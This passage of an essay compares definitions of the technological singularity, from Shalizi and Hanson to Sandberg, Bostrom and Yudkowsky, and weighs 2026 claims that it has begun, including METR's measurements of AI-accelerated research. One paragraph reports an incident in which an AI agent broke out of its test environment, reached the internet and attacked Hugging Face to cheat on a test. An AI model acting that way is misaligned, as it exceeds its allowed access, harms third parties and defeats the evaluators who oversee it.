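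Shalizi's most original item is the creation of vast, inhuman systems of information-processing, communication and control. He means "the self-regulating market system" and modern bureaucracies, public or private. They play the role that superintelligence plays in other accounts, but he says they are "not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence", so they fail any definition that requires a superhuman mind. They fit the metasystem view much better, because prices and official records combine information that no single person has, and the results constrain even the traders and officials who produce them.

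One objection is that ancient Rome had markets and imperial China had a civil service. The economic historian Karl Polanyi partly answered this by arguing that the "self-regulating market", an economy in which land, labour and money are themselves for sale, was new in the nineteenth century. J. W. Mason, in *The Singularity Is Over*, accepts Shalizi's argument but thinks "capital" would be a more precise name for the market system.

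The last item is the "implacable drive" of these systems to expand. This only faintly resembles an intelligence explosion, in which Good's machines get better at designing machines. A market can spread to more villages without getting better at anything, which is how empires had expanded for thousands of years.

The industrial revolution therefore passes the tests about society and fails those about minds. The list is loose, but it rules out nearly all of history before about 1750. Rome had a bureaucracy and a drive to expand, and farming transformed human life, but neither brought technology that changed beyond recognition within a lifetime or two. The list does not rule out the century after 1918, which had more of almost everything on it. Mason says that innovation has been slower in the past half-century than in any other fifty years since the late eighteenth century, but this would be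 a reason to end the singularity around 1960 rather than in 1918.

Shalizi's argument therefore does not count against Vinge or Good, but it is a serious problem for anyone who defines the singularity only by how fast and how deeply society changes and still places it in the future.

### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson also finds singularities in the past, but he identifies them from economic data. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he defines a singularity as "an overwhelming departure from prior trends", followed by uneven and very rapid change. His singularities are the shifts between growth modes, and each mode has its own steady doubling time. For the foraging era, he uses population as a proxy for the economy.

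| Growth mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode | Number of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 250,000 years | | 9 |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times | 7 |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times | 10 so far |

Growth within each mode is exponential, so it stays finite. A shift replaces one steady growth rate with a higher one. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, suggests thinking of a new sector that grows inside the old economy. In the simplest version, the two sectors don't affect each other. For example, the old sector might start a thousand times larger and double every 900 years, while the new one doubles every 15 years.

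| Year | Old sector | New sector | Growth rate of the whole economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.08% |
| 75 | 1,059 | 32 | 0.2% |
| 150 | 1,122 | 1,024 | 2.2% |
| 225 | 1,189 | 32,768 | 4.5% |
| 300 | 1,260 | 1,048,576 | 4.6% |

The growth rate rises with the size of the economy for about two centuries, as in hyperbolic growth, and then levels off. Hanson can still call the shift a singularity because he defines the term by how far growth departs from the earlier trend. He thinks a further shift might cut the doubling time to between a week and a month, but growth would still be finite.

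Hanson's definition excludes fire, writing and computers, because none of them changed the economy's basic growth rate. He measures suddenness against the old doubling time, so the shift to farming counts as sudden. It took a few thousand years, which is short compared with a doubling time of 250,000 years, though nobody alive at the time could have noticed it.

The evidence for separate modes is weaker than it looks. In the 2000 paper, a formula with three modes fits the data with an average error of 1.7%, against 10% for a hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2004. However, the three-mode formula has more adjustable parameters, and Hanson has only two population estimates for the period before 10,000 BC. In his preferred version, the industrial mode also has a doubling time of 6.3 years instead of 15 and does not overtake the older mode until 2020.

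AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) offers no considered view, but reports that the industrial revolution looks almost perfectly on trend on a chart of doubling time against world output. It describes the analysis behind the chart as very crude. Holden Karnofsky's *A note on historical economic growth* treats it as undisputed that modern growth is dramatically faster, but says that either continuous acceleration or a new growth mode could explain this. If growth had been accelerating all along, the industrial revolution did not depart from the trend, so it was not a singularity by Hanson's definition.

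Growth rates are also a poor guide to how a civilisation is organised. States, empires and world religions all arose during the farming mode without a lasting change in the doubling time. Hanson does suggest one connection. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when the world economy still took about a century to double. He thinks this is weak evidence that the new sector was a new way of spreading knowledge, through specialists who write for each other. Before that, knowledge had spread mainly with seeds and tools. If he is right, the change in organisation came before the faster growth.

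### Transitions that people learned to govern

In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) denies that any past transition was a strict singularity. The closest cases he finds are writing, the printing press, the Black Death, the Columbian Exchange (the movement of people, crops and diseases between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1492), the industrial revolution, nuclear weapons and the internet. All were disruptive, but he argues that new norms and institutions eventually made them governable. For example, rules for printing took decades to develop, and deterrence and treaties allowed ordinary life to continue alongside nuclear weapons. He calls these events "phase transitions" rather than singularities, whereas Sandberg uses "phase transition" for one of the meanings of "singularity".

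Makrehchi gives no formal definition of a strict singularity, but he describes it as a break in which familiar laws, trends and tools of government could quickly become obsolete. He proposes five tests of whether AI is causing one:

- whether simple trends stop predicting what AI can do
- whether AI systems improve themselves without human oversight
- whether harm grows faster than people can control it
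- whether computing power, energy and data stop limiting progress
- whether change overwhelms labour markets, education and law within months, before they can adapt over several years

People can apply these tests while a change is under way, which is an advantage over Shalizi's checklist.

Shalizi and Makrehchi agree that industrialisation transformed society and produced new institutions. Shalizi counts these institutions as part of a singularity, while Makrehchi treats them as evidence that none took place. Which view is right depends on whether people control markets and bureaucracies or are controlled by them. Nineteenth-century labour laws support Makrehchi, because they show that governments could deliberately change factory conditions during industrialisation. Shalizi could correctly reply that enforcing the laws took more bureaucracy, but people can steer a process even if they need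 officials to do it.

However, the Columbian Exchange shows that "eventually governable" is a low standard. Makrehchi says that evolving states and markets absorbed it, but these were largely the conquerors' own. The Aztec and Inca empires did not survive invasion and disease, which also killed most of the people of the Americas. For the peoples of the Americas, human affairs as they knew them did not continue. Historians usually belong to societies that came through a transition, so past transitions tend to look governable in hindsight. Makrehchi's distinction between months and years makes his claim more demanding, but the Aztec capital fell in 1521, two years after the Spanish landed.

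### Singularities and historical periods

Shalizi closes with Hegel's image of the owl of Minerva, which flies only at dusk, meaning that people understand an age only as it ends. If we can recognise a singularity only afterwards, it may be just a boundary between periods, like the end of the Middle Ages. DeLong gives some reason to suspect this, because he calls 1776 to 1914 the real singularity but then divides modern history into stages from 1750 to 1870 and from 1870 to 2010. Historians choose such dates to help organise a story, and it is hard to imagine an observation that would refute them.

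DeLong also argues that before 1800 the economy changed so little in a century that historians could treat it as background, whereas since about 1750 economic change has driven events. On this account, the boundary separates periods that need different kinds of explanation. A historian can explain most of the politics of the fifteenth century without mentioning productivity growth, but could not do so for the twentieth.

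Hanson's figures suggest testing for such a boundary by extending the old trend past it and seeing how badly the prediction fails. At the pace of the farming era, the world economy would have grown by about 8% in the twentieth century, but it grew about 37-fold. Most boundaries between historical periods would produce a far smaller error.

The same method can help date the end of the break. When Hanson fitted a model with four growth rates to the data up to 1900, it predicted 35-fold growth over the next hundred years. This suggests that the new trend was already clear enough by 1900 to extrapolate, which gives Shalizi's early end date some support that his checklist does not provide. This support is limited because Hanson chose the model knowing how the twentieth century had turned out, and his preferred three-mode formula predicted only 22-fold growth from the same data.

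A singularity in this sense is a historical boundary at which extrapolation fails by an extreme amount. The people who live through it may not notice it, just as nothing about the first cells that stayed together would have shown that animals would descend from them. Used this way, the word doesn't refer to a unique event, since Hanson counts at least two singularities in the past, and perhaps four if the growth of animal brains and of the early universe also count as eras. A claim to be living through one can't be confirmed until the new trend has lasted long enough to compare with the old.

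## The case that the word names several different things

Kurzweil, Vinge, Hanson and Shalizi all write about "the singularity", but they may be writing about different things rather than offering rival theories of one event. A geographer who studies river banks and an economist who studies savings banks don't disagree about what a bank is. If "singularity" is ambiguous in the same way, people can still defend or refute the claims made under each meaning, but there is no single concept for them to argue about.

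### Nine meanings

In 1998, Sandberg distinguished three kinds of singularity, which the writer Damien Broderick listed in a comment in *Vinge's Singularity Concept*. In the first, people change into something completely different and unknowable. In the second, progress reaches its fastest point and begins to slow. The third is a date after which nobody can predict or understand much. By the time Sandberg wrote his overview of singularity models, he had found nine meanings in the literature.

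The table gives one proponent of each, most of whom have already appeared. Of the others, Gary Flake is a computer scientist, Theodore Modis is a physicist who studies growth curves, and the Singularity Institute was a research organisation concerned with AI.

| Meaning | What happens | Proponent |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Ray Kurzweil |
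| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of still better technology | Gary Flake |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | I. J. Good |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Technology creates minds smarter than humans | Singularity Institute |
| Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman minds make the future impossible to predict | Vernor Vinge |
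| Phase transition | New forms of organisation appear | Valentin Turchin |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection brings larger gains but less stability, and ends in a crisis | Didier Sornette |
| Inflexion point | Growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down | Theodore Modis |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress becomes infinite at a finite date | Few if any, perhaps Frank Tipler |

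Sandberg accepts that some of these meanings may imply others, but he warns that writers often conflate things that will probably happen at the same time but don't have to. He finds several meanings in Vinge's 1993 essay alone. He adds that a singularity could be global, or local to one machine or a small group, and that it could unfold on the timescale of computers, hardware development, human lives or history. Nine meanings, two scopes and four timescales give 72 combinations, though not all of them make sense.

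The models Sandberg reviews show that one meaning of the word can apply without another. For example, machines could become superintelligent without any acceleration. He formalises a sketch by Yudkowsky in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises in a straight line. Suppose that machines start at zero and gain one point a year, on a scale where all humans fall between 98 and 102. For almost a century the machines seem hopelessly stupid, and then they pass the whole human range in four years. People would be startled, even though progress had been steady throughout.

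A prediction horizon can arise without growth or superhuman minds. In a model by Kay Hamacher, the quantity of a product on the market sets its price, and producers use that price to decide how much to supply next. Depending on the shapes of the supply and demand curves, prices may settle, repeat in a cycle or become chaotic. When prices are chaotic, small errors in forecasters' data grow exponentially. If errors doubled every season, an error of 0.1% would exceed 100% after ten seasons, and forecasts for later seasons would be worthless.

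Some of the nine meanings describe opposite kinds of growth. Infinite progress requires a percentage growth rate that keeps rising. An inflexion point belongs to an S-shaped curve, on which growth slows as it approaches a ceiling. On the standard S-curve, the gain per year is largest at the inflexion point, halfway to the ceiling, but the percentage growth rate falls from the beginning and has halved by then.

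The meanings also require different evidence. Historical data on growth can support or weaken the claim that change is accelerating, but Sandberg thinks such data probably can't confirm or refute an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon. For instance, the failure of von Foerster's population formula is no evidence about whether a machine could design a better machine.

### Bostrom's three claims

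Sandberg sorts most of his list into three groups and credits Nick Bostrom with first noticing them. In his comment for the same collection as Brin, Bostrom separated three things that "the singularity" might refer to: Verticality, a time when technology develops extremely fast; Superintelligence, the creation of superhuman AI; and Unpredictability, a time beyond which we can predict nothing except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

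Vinge seemed to believe all three claims, but Bostrom couldn't tell whether they were all part of the definition. If Verticality and Superintelligence came true but the future turned out to be predictable, we could conclude either that there was no singularity or that there was one and Vinge was wrong about what it would be like. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but thought people should settle it so that they don't talk past each other.

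Scientists have faced similar choices, and have sometimes kept the word and sometimes dropped it. "Atom" comes from a Greek word for "uncuttable". When physicists learned to split atoms, they concluded that atoms have parts, not that atoms do not exist. Chemists once believed that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. When they found that burning things take up oxygen instead, they concluded that phlogiston did not exist. Physicists could keep the word "atom" because they had other ways to identify atoms, such as by their weights. Chemists had no other way to identify phlogiston, so the word had nothing left to refer to.

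People haven't agreed on another way to identify a singularity, so it's unclear whether a predictable one would still count. Bostrom leaned towards using superintelligence as the test. In a world with nanotechnology that could build almost anything atom by atom, but without superintelligence, he expected very fast progress but no singularity, because designing complex machines would still be a huge task. In a world with superintelligence but no nanotechnology, he thought there might still be one. He considered it unfortunate that some people had made Unpredictability part of the definition, because it creates "a mental block".

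Since each of the three claims can be true or false, there are eight possible outcomes. If a singularity requires all three to be true, one outcome counts. If any two are enough, four count, and if one is enough, seven do. Two people could therefore agree completely about what will happen and still disagree about whether a singularity is likely.

### Yudkowsky's three schools

In 2007, Yudkowsky divided writers on the singularity into three schools, and gave each a modest core claim and a strong claim.

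| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, so we can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive |
| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future different in kind | The future after that is absolutely unpredictable |
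| Intelligence explosion | Minds smarter than ours could use their intelligence to become smarter still | Each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, so superintelligence follows rapidly |

Yudkowsky holds that the core claims support each other. He doesn't explain how, but the links are easy to see. If technological change accelerates, people should be able to improve on human intelligence sooner. The improved minds could then improve themselves, which would speed up technology again. The further they got ahead of us, the less the future would resemble the past. The three core claims are therefore consistent, and evidence for one is some evidence for the others.

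The strong claims tend to contradict each other. Yudkowsky's example is a forecaster who extends Moore's law to 2099. Starting from 2007, when he was writing, a doubling every two years gives 46 doublings, or an increase of about 70 trillion-fold. If AI becomes smarter than humans in 2045, after 19 of these doublings, the other 27 depend on what superhuman minds will do. According to the strong event-horizon claim, nobody can predict that, so the forecaster cannot justify a figure for 2099.

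The forecast also conflicts with the strong claim about an intelligence explosion, because there is no reason to expect superhuman designers to keep to the pace of human ones. In Solomonoff's speed explosion, where the doubling time starts at two years and keeps halving, they would finish all 27 doublings by 2049, half a century earlier than the smooth curve predicts, unless physical limits stopped them first.

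The remaining conflict, which Yudkowsky doesn't illustrate, is between an absolute horizon and an explosion. Anyone who says that superhuman machines will rapidly improve themselves until they approach physical limits is predicting what those machines will do. If the machines' behaviour were absolutely unpredictable, we couldn't rule out that they would make one improvement and stop.

A careful writer can avoid these contradictions, for example by extrapolating smoothly up to the first superhuman AI, expecting an explosion after that, and claiming only that its results will be hard to predict in detail. But using one word for all three schools makes it easy to slip between them, using smooth curves to date the singularity, feedback to argue that it will be sudden, and the horizon to avoid describing the result. Yudkowsky complained about people who mash the schools together into "Singularity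 paste".

Yudkowsky also wanted each school to have an argument as well as a definition. An old list of questions and answers for the Extropians, the group whose email list hosted the 1998 debate, defined the singularity as the time when technology will develop fastest. He asked why this moment would be interesting and what would follow from it. By this standard, an intelligence explosion is a theory because it gives a reason to expect something, but an inflexion point is not one unless someone explains why growth should follow a curve that has one.

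### Four imagined futures

Four imagined futures show how much depends on the choice of definition.

- Slow superintelligence: human engineers gradually build machines far more capable than any person. The world economy grows by 5% a year, and familiar institutions carry on.
- Copied workers: companies run software copies of human minds, none of them more intelligent than the original person. Output doubles every month, and the copies do nearly all the work.
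- Foreseen explosion: machines redesign themselves until they are far superhuman, and transform the economy and government within a few years. Forecasters had described the main changes correctly ten years earlier.
- Ruinous war: a world war destroys governments and trade, and technology stagnates. Nobody can predict who will rule or how people will live.

The table shows which definitions each future meets, assuming that forecasts in the futures with slow superintelligence and copied workers are about as reliable as they are today.

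| Future | Extremely fast growth | Superintelligence | Intelligence explosion | Unpredictability | New forms of organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow superintelligence | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Copied workers | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Foreseen explosion | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ruinous war | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Every future in the table meets at least one definition of a singularity, but none meets them all. Growth of 5% a year doubles output in about 14 years, close to the 15 years Hanson gives for the industrial era. At that rate, an economist who looked only at growth would not notice that superintelligence had arrived.

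The future with copied workers resembles an economic model by Hanson that Sandberg reviews. In the model, machines become cheap enough to replace human workers, and the economy's doubling time falls from years to months. This happens partly because factories can make more machines to meet demand, whereas people take years to grow up. Sandberg expects brain emulations to have similar effects, since companies could copy them too.

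Output that doubles every month rises about 4,000-fold in a year. Even that may not meet Bostrom's definition of Verticality, which concerns the speed of technological development, because an economy can grow by making more of the same machines without inventing anything.

The war meets Bostrom's definition of Unpredictability as he worded it, but Vinge would not have called it a singularity. In 1983 he wrote that a story set more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between "so that the world remains intelligible" (quoted in Singularity Weblog's *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*). He saw war as a way for a novelist to prevent the singularity. Vinge's definition also requires that superhuman minds cause the prediction horizon.

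Vinge could also object that the foreseen explosion is impossible, because forecasters can't anticipate what superhuman minds will do. He may be right, but this would be a discovery about such minds. He would need a way to identify singularities before he could discover that they are all unpredictable.

The transhumanist philosopher Max More predicted a singularity by the Singularity Institute's definition while denying that there would be one by his own. In a comment in the same collection as Brin's, he had no doubt that people would eventually achieve human-level AI. But he thought that large improvements beyond it might take years, decades or even centuries, and that superintelligences would have to work with slower people, companies and machines. He therefore expected progress to accelerate without coming near "the verticality needed for a Singularity".

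In an email that Finney and colleagues include, Damien Sullivan argued that the singularity had already happened. He had heard that no single person can fully understand a Boeing 747, and concluded that companies are already superintelligences that make things too complex for any one mind. Sullivan and More could agree about what AI and companies can do and still give opposite answers about the singularity.

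### Proposals to replace or drop the word

This ambiguity has made the subject harder to discuss. Hanson tried to keep the 1998 email debate to Vinge's concept. On 11 September he said he hadn't answered Bostrom's analysis of nanotechnology and uploads (human minds copied into computers) because Vinge had explicitly disavowed it. Five days later, Vinge wrote that he didn't think he had ruled out Bostrom's upload scenario, though he added that Hanson might know better than he did what he had said.

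The word can also lead people to dismiss the subject. Sandberg complains that many assume a technological singularity must involve something becoming infinite, and so ignore it as physically impossible. He notes that some critics want to avoid the term, and cites Tim Tyler's essay *The Singularity Is Nonsense*.

Other writers have tried to replace the term or narrow its meaning. Broderick preferred "the Spike", after the shape of a steep curve on a graph, and Chislenko preferred "Concept Horizon". Each name fits one meaning better than "singularity" does but leaves out the others. In 1998 Hanson proposed keeping the word but dropping part of its meaning. He asked Vinge to disavow the claim that things after the singularity are "completely unknowable", and to rebuke fans who used it to stop other people from analysing the future. Ten years later, though, Hanson added another meaning by using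 the word for past shifts in economic growth.

Bostrom mentions in *Superintelligence* that Vinge and Kurzweil had popularised the idea of a singularity, but he avoids the word and uses narrower terms. The Singularity Institute also dropped the word from its name and is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, describes the term as inconsistently used and "no longer in much use by the AI alignment community", the researchers who try to make AI systems act as people intend. The word is still common in public claims about AI.

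These researchers now talk about an "intelligence explosion", a "hard takeoff" or "FOOM". A hard takeoff is a sudden transition to superintelligence, and FOOM means much the same. The newer terms separate the speed of the transition from its mechanism, which "singularity" does not. A hard takeoff could happen without self-improving machines, if human researchers made a sudden large advance. Self-improvement could also be gradual, at least at first. AISafety.info reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano considers an intelligence explosion very likely but predicts a slow takeoff. His view would be hard to state if "singularity" were the only word available.

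Splitting one vague word into several narrower ones helps only if people keep the new meanings separate, and according to AISafety.info, people have used the new terms in overlapping and changing ways. The terms can also be misleading, since Christiano's "slow takeoff" eventually leads to hyperbolic growth, which most people would not call slow.

### Literal, metaphorical or meaningless

Another argument for dropping the word takes the form of a trilemma, which offers three options and finds something wrong with each. Its target is singularitarianism, the view that a technological singularity is likely to happen soon and that people should act to make it beneficial, or at least harmless. The trilemma's three horns are:

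- If "singularity" has a literal sense, it refers to a mathematical artefact that appears in theories but probably never in nature.
- If it has a metaphorical sense, the data do not settle whether the singularitarians are right, because a curve that levels off fits the history of technology as well as one that keeps rising exponentially.
- If it has neither sense, singularitarian claims are meaningless.

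The conclusion is that people should stop using the concept and work on real problems instead.

The literal horn assumes that a mathematical singularity involves something like dividing by zero. Vinge never meant that anything would become infinite. His notes for *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* describe a singularity as a place where some regularity is lost, and mathematicians do use the word this way. The function |x|, which turns negative numbers into positive ones, is finite everywhere but has a sharp corner at zero, where its slope is undefined. If an economy's growth rate jumped overnight from 3% to 30%, the graph of its output would have a similar corner. In practice the corner would probably be rounded, so this singularity too would be an idealisation, though of a real change.

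The metaphorical horn is a good objection to anyone who infers a singularity from exponential curves alone. The early part of an S-curve looks almost the same as an exponential, so past data can't show which one technology is following. This doesn't refute Good, whose argument depends on what machines can design, or Vinge, whose argument depends on the limits of human understanding. The objection also concerns the evidence for a singularity, not whether the concept is meaningful. If two theories fit the data equally well, we should wait for better data before choosing between them, but both must already mean something for data to bear on them.

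A supporter of the trilemma could object that this makes escape too easy, because a writer can always give the word another meaning. In *Through the Looking-Glass*, Humpty Dumpty uses "glory" to mean "a nice knock-down argument" and insists that words mean whatever he chooses. The objection works quite well against Hanson, who defines a singularity as an overwhelming departure from earlier trends and could have used that phrase instead. It works less well against writers who use the word for a theory that takes several pages to explain, since they need a short name for it.

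The trilemma is therefore a reason to ask every writer which sense they mean, but it does not show that every sense is empty.

### Could "singularity" be a cluster concept?

The best argument against dropping the word is that many useful words have no single definition. Biologists often define a species as a group whose members can breed with one another. But bacteria reproduce by dividing, and nobody can test whether two fossil animals could have mated. Biologists use other criteria for these cases and still find the word "species" indispensable. "Life" is similarly hard to define. Most living things feed, grow and reproduce, but mules are alive even though almost all of them are sterile, and biologists disagree about viruses.

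"Singularity" might be what philosophers call a cluster concept, a term that applies to anything with enough of the features on a list, even if no single feature is essential. The list would include fast growth, superhuman minds, unpredictability and new forms of organisation. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* similarly combines four elements in its definition, one of which is inherent unpredictability. It argues that we can expect superintelligent beings to have ideas we can't now conceive, even though we can't say what those ideas will be. Expecting a profound change is then consistent with being unable to describe it, provided the unpredictability isn't absolute.

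A cluster concept is useful only if its features occur together often enough that finding some of them is a good reason to expect the rest. A naturalist who catches an unknown beetle can safely infer that it had parents, needs food and will die. The concept also needs clear examples, so that people can settle doubtful cases by comparison. Biologists debating whether viruses are alive can compare them with cats and oak trees, which they agree are alive. "Singularity" has no such examples. The industrial revolution is the best documented candidate, and it brought faster growth and new institutions but no superhuman minds. Even if everyone counted it as a singularity, one partial example couldn't show that the features usually occur together.

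Defenders can answer that the features would have a common cause. Machines far more capable than people could speed up invention, act in ways we can't foresee, and take over work that companies and governments now do. Sandberg finds that Ulam's sentence and Good's argument share the idea that accelerating technology leads rapidly to a state that would challenge the present human condition. Yudkowsky's view that the core claims support each other also favours this defence.

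A shared cause can justify grouping features together before anyone fully understands it. In 1982, American health officials gave the name AIDS to a set of illnesses that doctors kept seeing in the same patients, and researchers identified the virus a year later. But nobody has yet seen the features of a singularity appear together, so writers have to infer the cluster from a cause that they only expect to exist. Each feature could also arise from a different cause. Copied human minds could produce very fast growth, a war could make the future unpredictable, and machines could become superintelligent through steady progress without acceleration.

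People could instead define the singularity by its cause, as whatever changes follow from superhuman intelligence. This definition is coherent and close to Vinge's own view. It would exclude the industrial revolution and von Foerster's population explosion, however fast or disorienting they were. It would also make the word mostly unnecessary, since people could talk about superintelligence and describe its effects one by one.

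The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, defends the word as a metaphor that hides distractions and brings out essential features. It presents the singularity as an answer to the question of what happens if technology keeps accelerating, but explains the metaphor through black holes, where our ability to predict breaks down. The metaphor makes it easy to miss that the step from accelerating growth to unpredictability needs a separate argument. Growth can be fast and still predictable, as in a savings account with a high fixed interest rate.

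Future observations could still make "singularity" a good cluster concept. Suppose that, as machines overtook people at more and more kinds of work, economic growth sped up, forecasts failed more often and institutions changed faster. The word would then describe a real pattern, and people could use it without agreeing on an exact definition. But if machines surpassed people at almost all intellectual work while the economy grew by 5% a year and courts and governments carried on as before, the features would not have occurred together, and each would need its own name.

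## Whether a singularity has begun

Most writers on the singularity place it in the future. But in 2025 and 2026, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who helped to found the company, said it had already begun. The evidence needed to judge their claim depends on how the singularity is defined.

### What Altman and Musk declared

Klainerman recounts that on 23 February 2025 Musk said, "We are on the event horizon of the singularity." That June, Altman (2025) opened *The Gentle Singularity* with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He added that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence, and that so far this was much less weird than it seemed it should be.

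Both men went further in July 2026. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Altman said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post about recent advances in AI.

Neither man defined the term in these statements, but Altman's essay suggests what he meant. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* summarises his forecast as several feedback loops running at once. AI improves research, which leads to better AI and robots, which build the infrastructure for still more powerful AI. This is close to an intelligence explosion, with robots and construction added. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, also takes Altman's event horizon to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself, while Klainerman takes it to be a point of no return.

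AI could begin to improve itself while people could still stop it. An incident in July 2026 gives some evidence about this. An agent powered by two OpenAI models broke out of a closed testing environment, got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on a test. OpenAI was able to shut the models down. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI also paused some of its training after the attack.

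One company could therefore still turn back, but it is less clear whether the whole industry could. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that several leading AI companies supported a call for a voluntary slowdown, but that President Trump and the head of the chip maker Nvidia disagreed with it. If companies and governments seriously tried to stop together and failed, that would support the claim that there is no way back.

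Brian Jackson, a research director whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought the attack did not show that a singularity had begun. The AI had escaped its test environment, but it had not set its own goals or become able to sustain itself. He is right that the models were still pursuing a task people had given them. But Good's argument does not require machines to choose their own goals, because a perfectly obedient machine could start an intelligence explosion if people told it to design a better machine.

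### Can a singularity be gentle?

"Gentle" can mean gradual or harmless. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, objects that Altman's essay is meant to reassure readers even though the default outcome is clearly not fine. He is disputing that the singularity will be harmless. Gradual change can still do enormous harm, so evidence that progress is smooth is little reason to think it is safe.

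A gradual singularity is a contradiction only under some definitions. If the word means hyperbolic growth, the growth can be slow at first but not near the end. If it means an intelligence explosion, the process can be slow as long as each machine still designs a better one, except in Yudkowsky's strong version, in which superintelligence follows rapidly.

A gentle singularity also fits badly with a strict prediction horizon. Altman says we have passed the event horizon, yet he sets out a timeline for the years after it. If nobody could foresee anything beyond that horizon, he would have no grounds for the timeline or for expecting the change to be gentle.

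The black hole metaphor better suits the claim that a singularity has already begun. A traveller can cross the horizon of a large black hole without noticing anything, so ordinary daily life is no evidence that humanity is still outside. The shift to farming that Hanson describes was also far too slow for anyone living at the time to notice. A change in how a civilisation is organised can therefore feel gentle to the people living through it, even if it looks immense in retrospect.

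Quiroz-Gutierrez contrasts the gradual singularity Altman describes with an unmistakable break, which he attributes to Kurzweil. That break is closer to Vinge's view, since Kurzweil's own curve is smooth. But Quiroz-Gutierrez identifies a weakness in the gradual version, which is that people could treat every new ability as another sign that the singularity has arrived. If ordinary life and extraordinary events both count as evidence for a gentle singularity, no observation can count against it. To make the claim testable, Altman would have to say what he expects to see by a certain date if there is no singularity.

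### What the AI companies have measured

The most detailed evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing its employees for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since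 October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods gave between 1.1 and 2.9.

For an intelligence explosion, the cause of the acceleration matters as much as its size. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain it. It roughly estimated that AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration. On that estimate, if the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old speed without AI's help. METR had no decisive evidence for this estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it.

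In informal polls, employees using the best internal model gave a much higher figure for their own work, estimating that AI made them around twelve times as productive. METR gave these answers little weight because people had not thought about them for long. Even if accurate, the answers would be compatible with a doubling overall. If AI made 55% of the work twelve times faster and left the other 45% unchanged, the whole job would take half as long.

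Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes how much of the company's AI research and development AI does. The scale, which Mint explains in *AI's role in building AI surging?*, runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a task if it can complete most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. AI either led or collaborated closely with people on more than 90% of the work. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

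These figures show that AI now helps to produce better AI, which is the beginning of Good's process, but not that each improvement makes the next one easier. The share of work that Claude leads cannot exceed 100%, so handing over more tasks cannot speed up the work indefinitely. The speed-up would continue only if the systems also kept getting better at those tasks.

Klainerman doubts that they will do so unaided. He accepts that the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites its own coding software, can improve its ability to make later changes. But he compares AI research with attempts to create life from ordinary chemicals, in which scientists can make many of the parts but can't get them to sustain one another. He expects that major improvements that need new ideas will still come from people for the foreseeable future.

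His comparison is fair as a description of full autonomy, which nobody has yet demonstrated, but it is a weaker argument against acceleration because the parts already work together when people connect them. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of the company's latest models, but he attributes its rapid progress in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation. METR estimates a much larger role for AI at Anthropic. The companies may differ, but the two judgements are not directly comparable because Pachocki was explaining a different measure.

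Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than METR thinks is ideal.

### One doubling and four possible curves

Suppose models took twelve months to gain a certain number of points on an index, then six months to gain the same number again. Their average rate of improvement has doubled. The table shows four possibilities for how many months each of the next three gains of that size could take.

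| Equal gains | One-off jump | Permanent step up in speed | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Third | 12 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Fourth | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Fifth | 12 | 6 | 2.4 | 0.75 |
| Time for all later gains to occur | no limit | no limit | no limit | ends at month 24 |

The first two gains are the same in every column, so no analysis of them can show which pattern is under way. In practice, the hyperbolic pattern would have to stop holding before month 24.

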